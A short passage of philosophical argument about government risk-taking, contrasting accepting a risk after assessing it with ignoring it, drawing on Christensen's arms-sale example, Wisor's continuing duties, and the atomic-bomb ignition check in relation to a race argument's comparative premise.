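In one of Christensen's examples, an official approves an arms sale to an oppressive government without consulting the evidence. The sale turns out to make no difference, as the evidence would have shown. Christensen thinks the official still appears to act wrongly, because the safety of innocent people was at stake and the official did not check.

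A government can accept a risk much as a surgeon does, by estimating the danger, looking for a safer way to get the same result, deciding that the gain is worth the risk and telling the people who will bear it. The government may be wrong, but others can examine its reasons, and it can change its mind when new facts arrive. Wisor would add duties that continue after the decision, such as compensating anyone harmed and working for rules that would spare the next government the same choice.

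A government that ignores a risk has done none of this. It cannot say that losing would be worse than the added risk, because it has not tried to find out how large that risk is. Premise 5 is a comparison between the two, so the race argument itself requires somebody to assess both.

Looking for danger sometimes takes the time that an official wants to save. A regulator who waives a toxicity study, for example, chooses to know less about the danger. This can be reasonable if the regulator has first asked what the study might reveal, how likely that is and whether a quicker test would reveal it too. The physicists who worked out whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air found a quick test that caused no delay.
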